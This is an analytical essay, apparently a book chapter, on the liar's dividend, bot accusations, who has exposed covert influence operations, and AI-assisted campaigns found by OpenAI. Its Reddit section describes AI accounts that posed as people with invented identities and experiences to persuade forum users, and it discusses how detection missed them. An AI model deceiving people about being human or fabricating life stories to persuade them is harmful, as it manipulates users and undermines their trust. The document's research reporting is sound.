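Someone caught by true evidence can call it fake, and the denial is easier to believe if people think fakes are common. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a problem in probability. Let q be the share of recordings that a viewer believes to be fabricated. A detector flags a share s of the fabricated recordings and, by mistake, a share f of the genuine ones. If a recording passes the detector, the probability that it is fabricated is

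q(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

A liar can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake when viewers are more suspicious, even if the evidence is equally good. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If a recording passes, a viewer who thinks 10% of recordings are fake should put the chance that it is fake at about 2%, and a viewer who thinks 40% are fake should put it at about 13%. Without a detector, the figures are 10% and 40%. A covert operator would benefit in the same way when dismissing leaked chat logs or payment records as forgeries.

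In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. They ran five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a true story about one of four politicians no longer in office, two from each party, who had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true amid so much misinformation. In the other, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters. A control group saw no reply. Everyone then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

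When the story was in writing, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by an average of 0.17 standard deviations across studies compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became more supportive.

For video, by contrast, calling genuine footage a deepfake gained the politician nothing detectable in three of four tests. The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which might have made the claim more plausible. But that survey also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and drew its participants from a different panel.

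The third experiment is the most useful for the question of public suspicion because it compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial. Politicians could deny stories long before anyone worried about bots or deepfakes, so if suspicion creates the dividend, a claim of misinformation should do better than "I never said that". It did better by 0.06 standard deviations, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.167). It clearly beat only the apology, by 0.10. So lying about a written report helps a politician, but Schiff and colleagues did not establish that it helps more because people suspect fakes. They point out that plain denials may have become more believable too, which their design could not test.

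They also found no loss of trust in the media when they compared the false claims with silence. Belief in the scandal fell only in the last study, which asked about it more clearly. In that study, 44% of the control group believed the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a denial. In a separate experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

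A newer experiment suggests that video may no longer offer much protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) conclude in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake may succeed. According to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*, just over 180 participants watched real videos of politicians whose slightly slurred speech suggested that they had been drinking. Politicians who claimed the video was a deepfake were rated higher on competence, leadership and credibility than those who apologised. But an apology admits the offence, so some of the gap may exist because confessing lowered the ratings. The result doesn't directly contradict the earlier video tests, which used silence as the comparison.

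Other work supports the view that video is more convincing than text. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. Takedown reports on covert operations consist mostly of written claims about accounts and technical links that readers can't inspect. If the pattern carries over from politicians' gaffes, operators would find these reports easier to deny than video evidence. However, nobody in these experiments was accused of running fake accounts.

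### When accusations become insults

Linvill and Warren (2020) write in *Foreign Influence Operations Don't Need to Succeed to be Effective* that people now commonly attack those they disagree with by calling them Russian trolls. This saves the accuser from answering the argument. Linvill and Warren offer no figures, but the rise in bot accusations that Assenmacher and colleagues found on Twitter is consistent with their claim.

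Using "bot" as an insult does a different kind of damage from ordinary oversuspicion. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the cautious public accused 60% of covert accounts and 10% of innocent ones. Suppose that people also call a random 30% of all accounts bots because they dislike what those accounts say. Now 72% of covert accounts and 37% of innocent ones are accused. The number of hits rises from 600 to 720, but precision falls from 1 in 168 to about 1 in 514. Sensitivity also falls, from about 1.5 to 0.9, because the insults don't depend on whether an account is covert. A listener who can't separate the insults from the sincere accusations should give less weight to both.

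That would be a reasonable response to weaker evidence, even without the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people respond less to a true one. The arithmetic depends on the insults being random. Precision could rise if people aimed them mainly at accounts that were covert, but disputes such as the one over American data centres give little reason to expect such accuracy.

The clearest case of politics interfering with a true warning comes from 2016. Frye recounts that the Obama White House wanted congressional leaders to join it in alerting the public to the scale of Russian interference. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, refused to sign, and threatened to accuse Obama of meddling in the election if the White House issued a statement alone. After weeks of delay, the two sides agreed on a weaker text that encouraged states to protect their election systems but didn't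 mention Russia. It went largely unnoticed. The delay happened because officials expected a true accusation to look partisan. General suspicion can't explain it, since the public was not especially suspicious of bots at the time.

People who look for covert operations can also come under suspicion. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz, CEO, The American Sunlight Project* describes how the journalists behind the "Twitter Files", a series based on Twitter's internal documents, accused researchers of helping the government to censor Americans. Jankowicz calls the allegations false. She runs an organisation in the same field, so she has a stake in the dispute, but her account shows how researchers who report a finding can face accusations as well as denials.

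### Suspicious people as an audience

People who distrust officials, newspapers and platforms may help detect covert influence, but they could also be attractive targets for it. An operator can tell them stories about hidden enemies and expect them to disbelieve any official correction.

Operators have spread conspiracy theories. In the 1980s, the Soviet and East German security services promoted the false claim that the U.S. Army had created HIV. Far-left activists in the United States had already been spreading the story. More recently, the U.S. State Department alleged that Russia used people and bots to amplify conspiracy theories about COVID-19, according to the Social Science Research Council. But neither case shows that the operators targeted people who were already distrustful.

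The accounts that Facebook removed in November 2018 give better evidence of the intended audience. One, @info.warriors, was devoted to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. Another, @anonymous.speak, attacked Facebook for taking down hundreds of accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour that October, in a post that copied its opening sentences from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. An account that was probably part of a covert operation was telling its followers to distrust the removal of covert operations. But the rest of the network addressed feminists, gun owners, atheists, Muslims, and fans of Jennifer Lawrence and various comedians, so the operator was probably not interested only in distrustful people.

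The idea that distrust makes people receptive has somewhat more support. In *From Panic to Policy*, Wilde reviews earlier research and writes that the perceived success of foreign interference seems to depend on existing doubt about a country's institutions and leaders. He also quotes the journalist Joshua Benton's view that most misleading information reaches people who are already misinformed or open to it. This could happen without any targeting, because people choose what they read and share. Showing that operators deliberately seek out suspicious people would require their instructions or the settings they used to buy advertisements. Without that evidence, the idea is plausible but largely untested.

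### The costs of playing the threat down

Linvill and Warren reject the advice to worry less about foreign operations. They accept that politicians sometimes sensationalise them, but think too much attention is better than too little. They compare a failed operation to a bomb that frightens people even though it doesn't go off. The operators lose little by trying. The Internet Research Agency had a budget of $1.25 million a month around the 2016 election, while a single American B-21 bomber costs more than $550 million. Suspended accounts are easy to replace, and indicted operators in Russia will never stand trial.

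If an operation does harm by making people doubt what they read, publicity about it can spread the doubt further. Linvill and Warren's own example of the damage is users dismissing each other as Russian trolls, which users can do only if they have heard of Russian trolls. Linvill and Warren's case for attention is stronger when an operation can do harm without publicity, or when exposing it early would stop it.

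Frye sees danger in such operations, especially the theft and release of private documents and attacks on election systems. In 2016, hackers believed to be working for Russia scanned voter databases in at least 21 states. In Frye's view, this showed the White House that the hackers could cause chaos on election day, or discredit a victory by Hillary Clinton by claiming to have altered the results. Such a claim would have been perception hacking, but officials who assumed that every alarming claim was a bluff would have been wrong about the real intrusion behind it. Frye wants the public to stay vigilant too, but warns that exaggeration lets the losing side blame its defeat on foreigners.

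Doubt can even work against a covert operation. Before the 2017 French presidential election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign expected Russian hackers to steal and publish its emails, so it planted false documents among the real ones. When the stolen material came out, the French authorities used the forgeries to discredit the leak. Readers had good reason to suspect the documents, but they depended on the campaign to tell them which ones it had forged.

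## The view that detection depends on data the public lacks, and who has found real operations

On the third view, exposing covert influence nearly always takes private knowledge, such as which documents the Macron campaign had forged itself. A platform can see which device an account logs in from, an advertising department knows who paid, an AI company can read what its customers typed, and an employee can copy the files. Readers see only the posts, which the operator wrote to look sincere. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, observed that people's understanding of influence operations comes largely from social media companies' data. If nearly every case depends on private data, a suspicious public would expose few operations that a trusting one would miss.

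The earlier example of a million accounts shows how much such data can help. Suppose half of the 1,000 covert accounts log in from a device that dozens of other accounts also use, and one innocent account in 10,000 does the same, perhaps from a computer in an internet café. A platform that flagged every such account would catch 500 covert accounts and about 100 innocent ones, so it would be right five times in six, compared with once in 168 for the cautious public.

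This platform would gain little from public tips. If it checked only the accounts the cautious public accused, it would catch about 300 covert accounts instead of 500, because the public overlooks 40% of them. It would also flag about 10 innocent accounts instead of 100, but a second automatic check could probably achieve that too. Tips become valuable when checks are slow, for example when an analyst has to read an account's history, because someone then has to choose which accounts to check first.

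Private data can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could come from an ordinary user or from someone running a covert operation. An AI company therefore also has to decide how much suspicion justifies action, and a low threshold would disrupt innocent customers.

### The Breakout Scale

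Investigators can often see how far an operation spread without knowing whether it persuaded anyone. Ben Nimmo, who later investigated operations for Meta and OpenAI, proposed a way to compare their spread in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
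3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside the social platforms pick it up.
5. A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplifies it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Most of the operations OpenAI tracks stay in the first two categories. For instance, OpenAI assigned Category One to a network on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

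The scale records the furthest point an operation reached, so a single remark by a politician can raise the score of a campaign that hardly anyone read. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and works less well for others. An operation that privately misled a few officials, for example, could do serious harm and still score very low.

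### Who found ten operations

The table covers ten well-documented cases, which are not a random sample. The running times are only as accurate as the earliest date that someone could establish for each case.

| Operation (year exposed) | First known clue | Finder | Time running | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency's American accounts (2017) | Advertising purchases | Facebook | About 3 years | Posts may have reached 126 million people on Facebook |
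| U.S. military-linked network (2022) | Platform data on linked accounts | Twitter and Meta | About 5 years | Most posts drew few or no likes |
| Doppelganger (2022) | Cloned news websites | German journalists | About 4 months | Category Two at most, in OpenAI's 2024 rating |
| DCWeekly (2023) | A false story traced to its source | Clemson University researchers | About 4 months | A congresswoman linked to a story |
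| Tenet Media (2024) | Payments through shell companies | U.S. investigators | About 10 months | 16 million YouTube views |
| GoLaxy (2025) | Internal company documents | A leaker | About 5 years, according to the documents | Unknown |
| Build American AI's paid posts (2026) | An offer of money | The journalist who received it | Unknown | Unrated |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | AI-generated social media posts | OpenAI | 18 months | Low Category Three |
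| "Bogus Bylines" (2026) | ChatGPT accounts | OpenAI | About 15 months | Category Four |
| "Dark Clark" (2026) | Internal reports written with ChatGPT | OpenAI | At least 7 months | Category Five |

An AI company found three of the ten operations, platforms found two and journalists found two. University researchers, government investigators and a leaker each found one. No case is known to have started with an ordinary user's suspicion, although journalists and platforms may not always mention tips from readers. The table leaves out X's suspension of 13,000 accounts in October 2026 because the number of accounts doesn't show what the first clue was or how many operations were involved.

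The Internet Research Agency is the hardest case to credit to one finder. A Russian reporter got inside its St. Petersburg office in 2013, hackers leaked its emails in 2014, and a former employee, Lyudmila Savchuk, sued it in 2015. That December, the American journalist Adrian Chen, who kept a list of the agency's accounts, said on a podcast that many had started posing as conservative Americans and tweeting about Donald Trump. In 2016 Heber Brown III, a Baltimore pastor, challenged the people behind a Facebook page called Blacktivist, who were promoting a march in Baltimore but had no ties to the city. He was right to be suspicious, but nothing he could see linked the page to St. Petersburg.

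Facebook announced in September 2017 that a review of its advertising sales had found about $100,000 worth of advertisements bought by some 470 connected accounts and pages that were probably run from Russia. It had also searched for weaker signs of a Russian buyer, such as an American internet address combined with Russian language settings, and found about $50,000 worth of other advertisements. The connected accounts made their first purchases in June 2015, so Facebook had held the decisive records for two years without searching them. This is a problem for the strong form of the third view, because data are no use for detection until the people who hold them suspect something, and outsiders' warnings can give them a reason to look.

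Twitter and Meta removed the network linked to the American military in the summer of 2022 and gave its data to outside research groups, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The accounts posed as independent news outlets and ordinary people in the Middle East and Central Asia, and criticised Russia, China and Iran. Only about a fifth had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later attributed the network to people associated with the U.S. military. The *Washington Post* reported that Facebook had privately warned the Pentagon about such accounts in 2020, two years before the public heard of them.

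Two cases started from evidence anyone could have seen. Doppelganger copies the websites of real newspapers to undermine support for Ukraine (Michigan Public, 2024), and a careful reader could notice the slightly wrong web addresses. Meta said it began its investigation after reading German journalists' reports. DCWeekly, which posed as a Washington news site, carried the false story about Ukrainian yachts. Researchers at Clemson traced the story to the site and used public internet records to connect the site to an American living in Moscow.

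These two operations also had the shortest known running times in the table. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and conspicuous operations may be easier to catch early. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the idea that outsiders can only confirm what the companies already know.

Detecting the other cases took insiders or confidential records. U.S. prosecutors alleged in 2024 that employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, which reporters identified as Tenet Media, to pay for videos by popular American commentators. According to the indictment, the commentators didn't know where the money came from, and questions about the company's supposed rich backer were answered with an invented résumé. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published an analysis of about 400 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company.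 The documents described a system for running realistic AI personas, past work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the U.S. Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network. The documents are good evidence of what the company offered its clients, but weaker evidence of what it carried out.

Build American AI, a group whose donors are not public, offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She instead described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026, as Obsolete recounts. If she had accepted, her followers would have had no way to see the offer.

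### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with an investigation of AI-generated social media posts. Users very likely in Russia had asked ChatGPT to write comments, mostly in English, and to remove any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian. Many of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged the West.

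The website contained plenty of evidence that something was wrong. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere online. The site named an Australian professor of food science as the author of an article on migration. An article on Germany called the country's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, so a machine had probably translated the article from Russian or a related language.

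The list of experts was just as easy to check. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that it included two scholars who had died before the institute existed. One living academic on the list learned of it only when the reporter called. According to Brandt in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, at least three others on the list were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, and none of them had heard of the institute.

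OpenAI nevertheless knew of no earlier report on the campaign. The institute had registered its website in February 2025 and published nothing on it before that October, judging by the archived copies that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined. A suspicious reader with a search engine could have shown that the site was a sham for most of a year. Perhaps nobody did because few people visited it. Typical posts drew few views, although the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

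However, a reader could not have shown who was behind it. Even with the operators' Russian-language prompts, OpenAI could not explain how the operators were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute at conferences. The institute said it was a legitimate think tank and argued that other people's use of its name and publications didn't prove it had cooperated with them. That defence doesn't explain the copied articles or the borrowed experts, though an honest organisation could reasonably make it if others had used its name and work without its involvement.

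Brandt, a former director of the U.S. government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concludes that AI companies can see important activity that platforms and governments may miss. She wants them to publish such reports routinely. In this case, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fake research papers on real academic websites.

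### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

Six weeks later, OpenAI exposed a far more successful Russian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026. The report covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts. The Russian group, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its members used ChatGPT mostly for office work, such as writing reports to an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to produce the propaganda itself.

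The reports described a body called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Its leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. The operators used her name to hire researchers in Latin America, pay their salaries and direct their work (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center, many of them original research. The operators also discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire, which persuaded OpenAI that they ran the center rather than just watching it.

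OpenAI concluded that the employees "were not aware that they were working for a Russian group". It inferred this from the available evidence, and an employee's private doubts might not have shown up in the operators' reports. If the conclusion is right, it is a serious problem for the alarm view. These people had a boss, assignments and a salary from the operation, and still did not realize who was behind it. A suspicious reader who looked up one of them would have found a real person doing sincere work.

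Other parts of the operation were cruder. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and fake audio of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

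The operation received its Category Five rating because of a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. They also claimed that some schools complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

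This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached Category Five. The rating depends on one politician's reaction to a real event that a forged email had caused. Fact-checking the event would have confirmed it. To expose the deception, someone at a school would have had to ring the education authority and ask whether the email was genuine. Suspicion could have stopped the hoax at that point, without any private data.

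The operators' reports were useful to OpenAI, but the operators sometimes took credit for things they had not done, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. Some of the stunts they claimed, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, had already been linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisations. The operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. Leaked documents published in February 2026 indicated that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology, and in July other researchers found invoices showing that it paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Lautman notes that nobody has tied those accounts to Dark Clark, and OpenAI could not establish that the same organisation was behind both.

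People outside OpenAI had already noticed parts of the operation. An Ecuadorian fact-checking outlet, Lupa Media, covered the recruitment video in March, seven months before OpenAI's report, and Bolivian officials knew that the water story was false. They could expose each fake without knowing that the same people had made the others. OpenAI could link the fakes because the operators had described their work to its chatbot. Darren Linvill of Clemson told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught". If they had written their reports themselves, OpenAI might have found very little.

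Professional editors missed the second operation. The accounts behind "Bogus Bylines" seemed to originate in Iran, and OpenAI thought they looked like the work of a firm for hire. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI counted almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. According to NPR, NBC News found that one outlet, the Middle East Monitor, had published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which drew little response and rated only Category Two.

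OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes an earlier use of this method, in which a likely Chinese group used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles and placed them on Latin American news sites, sometimes with a byline that named a Chinese company. Linvill thinks AI made a real difference to the Iranian group, because a few years ago it would have struggled to write English that editors accepted as authentic. Awkward language was one of the few clues a wary reader had, and the Burke Institute's operators asked ChatGPT to remove it.

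### Effects on opinion

A high rating on the Breakout Scale doesn't mean that an operation changed anyone's mind. The most direct evidence comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023, *Nature Communications*), who surveyed nearly 1,500 Americans several times during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. In the campaign's last month, the average respondent was exposed to about 4 posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

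One percent of users also accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were unlikely to need persuading to vote for Trump, saw the most. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) studied 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017 and similarly found that contact with the agency's accounts made no substantial difference to any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The users who had such contact were already among the most polarised.

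Ruck, Rice and colleagues (2019) found, by contrast, that Trump's poll numbers rose by about one percentage point after weeks in which the agency's tweets gained an extra 25,000 retweets. They compared national totals over time, so another event could have caused both increases. Eady and colleagues followed individuals, which makes their evidence stronger, but they covered only Twitter and could not rule out small effects. Neither study measured the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole and released in 2016, which received far more news coverage at the time than the fake accounts did.

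Later experiments suggest that the content can be persuasive when people read it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested articles from real covert campaigns on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who had read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read a version written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) report that DCWeekly published more than twice as much after it started using AI, and that readers found its articles about as persuasive as before.

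The two kinds of result are compatible. Participants in an experiment have to read an article and are asked their opinion straight afterwards, whereas most real operations struggle to get anyone to read their material. Bogus Bylines tried to solve this by placing articles in outlets that already had readers, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Few people commented on the articles or shared them, so many of those followers may never have seen one.

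The small measured effects suggest that a typical missed operation does little harm, which weakens the argument that a miss is worse than a false alarm. That argument is stronger for the rare operation that reaches Category Five, but an accuser can't know in advance which operation will.

### Operations missing from the record

The table contains only operations that somebody caught. If private data are the best way to catch operations, the record will be full of operations that left such data and will miss the rest. For example, an operator who runs an AI model on a private computer never sends prompts to an AI company.

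Ecologists can estimate the size of an animal population, including the animals they never saw, from the overlap between two surveys. If one survey finds 30 foxes, a second finds 20, and 6 appear in both, the total is roughly 30 × 20 ÷ 6, or 100. Two companies could estimate the number of influence operations in the same way, but only if they searched independently. In practice they share leads, as OpenAI did with Meta in the Burke Institute case, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

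Even an operation that some officials know about can stay out of the public record for years. Reuters revealed in June 2024 that the U.S. military had used fake accounts to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The campaign began in 2020 and had ended by mid-2021, and former officials knew about it long before the public did. Some operators also return after exposure. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) concerns a Russian group that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The group was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

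The record also depends on who chooses to publish. OpenAI accounts for three of the ten cases partly because it publishes detailed reports. It reported on 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A company that found as many operations but told only the police would not appear in the table. The University of Zurich researchers who secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit are in the record because they disclosed the experiment themselves.

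Companies that publish threat reports gain from reporting that they caught a foreign government, and may be slower to report on a customer, their own government or themselves. A freelance journalist exposed a campaign by Build American AI, which belongs to a political network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund. There is no sign that OpenAI knew of the campaign and kept quiet. But if an AI company or its allies ran a covert operation, the public could hardly count on that company's threat reports to reveal it, so outsiders' suspicion would matter more.

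### The loss of detection teams

The third view is reassuring only if someone with access to the data is looking for operations. Since 2024 the U.S. government has closed most of the offices that did this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut down in December 2024 when Congress did not renew its authority, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced cuts that included the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt had led. Other offices were to absorb its core work.

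The administration argued that these offices had helped censor Americans or wasted money, and Rubio made the censorship charge when he closed the State Department's team. Their defenders reply that tracking foreign governments is not censorship. Whoever is right, the closures removed a source of leads. Just before the 2018 midterms, Facebook acted on a tip from U.S. law enforcement. Government agencies can also intercept communications and trace money across borders, which no platform can do.

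University research has shrunk as well. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped analyse the American military-linked network, had lost most of its staff by June 2024, after lawsuits and congressional investigations. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said some of its work would continue. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation cancelled grants for research on misinformation. The Clemson team that traced DCWeekly is still working, as Linvill's comments on the October cases show.

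In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Fewer of them have access to its replacement. Meta still removes covert networks and reports on them, but outsiders now have fewer ways to find a network that Meta missed or to check its account of one that it caught.

AI companies have filled part of the gap. Of the five cases in the table from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI found three, while a leaker and a journalist exposed the others. None came from a U.S. agency or a social media platform. With so few cases, this pattern could reflect which ones became well known. An AI company is also a limited substitute because it sees what operators type into its product, but not their bank transfers, phone calls or the accounts they run without its help.

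With these losses, more operations may run for years before anyone with the right data looks into them. Journalists, fact-checkers and people who receive an odd email or job offer will more often be the only ones in a position to raise doubts. The losses don't make the public any better at judging accounts, because readers still can't see login records.

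## Can people tell when AI is influencing them?

Readers can't see login records, but they may be able to tell from a message that AI wrote it or that it is pushing them towards something. They can notice one without the other. Someone shopping with a chatbot knows that it is a machine but may miss that it favours a sponsor. Someone reading a debate forum can see that a comment is trying to persuade but may not realise that a machine wrote it.

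### Hidden accounts on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, without telling anyone there. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta", which leaves a record of successful persuasion.

According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous abstract of the results, language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment before it was posted. Some replies drew only on the post itself. Others also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. The rest came from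 a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the forum's style.

Personalised AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time and unpersonalised ones 17%, so guessing at people's identities added little. Replies in the forum's own style earned one 9% of the time, and human comments 3%. The comparison with humans is weak because the models may have invented personal experiences, and people who did the same might also win more arguments. Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that allowed the models to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

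According to the abstract, users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The forum's moderators didn't notice the experiment either. They told users in April that they had learned of the accounts in March, when the researchers wrote to them (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). Ben Lee, Reddit's chief lawyer, said the company didn't know about the experiment until it was over (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

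Dozens of accounts posted about 1,780 comments over four months on a forum whose members enjoy finding flaws in arguments, and no member exposed them. This fits the view that detection depends on data the public lacks. But the members' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who suspected the accounts had reasons not to say so publicly.

One reason was the forum's Rule 3, which bars users from accusing each other of bad faith. The moderators expected people to worry that the rule also covered talk of fake AI accounts, since they noted in their announcement that it did not apply to the accounts named there. Before the announcement, a suspicious user could safely do little more than report a comment privately, and the researchers would not have seen the report. The announcement doesn't mention any such reports, but the moderators might not have learned much from a few complaints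 about separate comments.

The invented identities made accusations harder still. One account claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape, and another claimed to be a trauma counsellor. Anyone who asked them to prove they were human would have risked falsely accusing a real person and hurting them. The researchers also wrote their abstract while they still described the experiment as ongoing, before users knew to look back at the accounts.

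Reddit's software did better than its users, although it was designed to catch spam. The researchers said that automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of their 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, a reworded copy of a 404 Media report. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other people without telling the account holder. The figure matches the moderators' list, which shows 13 accounts as still active. The filters caught 62% of the accounts, but Lee's statement implies that nobody at Reddit realised they belonged to one operation. The bans also make the users' silence less informative, since users can't object to comments they can't see. How much less depends on when the bans took effect, which the researchers did not say.

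### What the comments had in common

After the announcement, the moderators released an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the tactics in 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or a personal history, and in 46% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 93% contained some disagreement or correction.

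People on the same forum write differently from the AI accounts. Earlier studies found that most of their comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. Jaidka and Ahmed call this difference the "discursive signature" of the AI accounts. They took their human figures from those earlier studies, not from the discussions the AI accounts joined, so some of the difference could reflect different topics or labelling methods. They also did not test whether readers noticed the difference.

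A difference between averages may not help much in judging a single comment. Nearly all the AI comments claimed some kind of authority, but so did a sizeable minority of the human ones. A reader who accused everyone claiming authority would catch almost every AI account, but would also accuse many people. The AI comments were also spread over 1,515 discussions, so a reader seldom saw two in the same one. An account's public history offered more evidence, about 46 comments on average, but a reader had to be suspicious enough to open it. Jaidka and Ahmed could see the pattern clearly because they already knew which accounts to study.

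The exposure of the experiment probably made people more suspicious. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert asking whether the forum's users would still trust that they were not talking to bots.

### Recognising AI text and AI conversation partners

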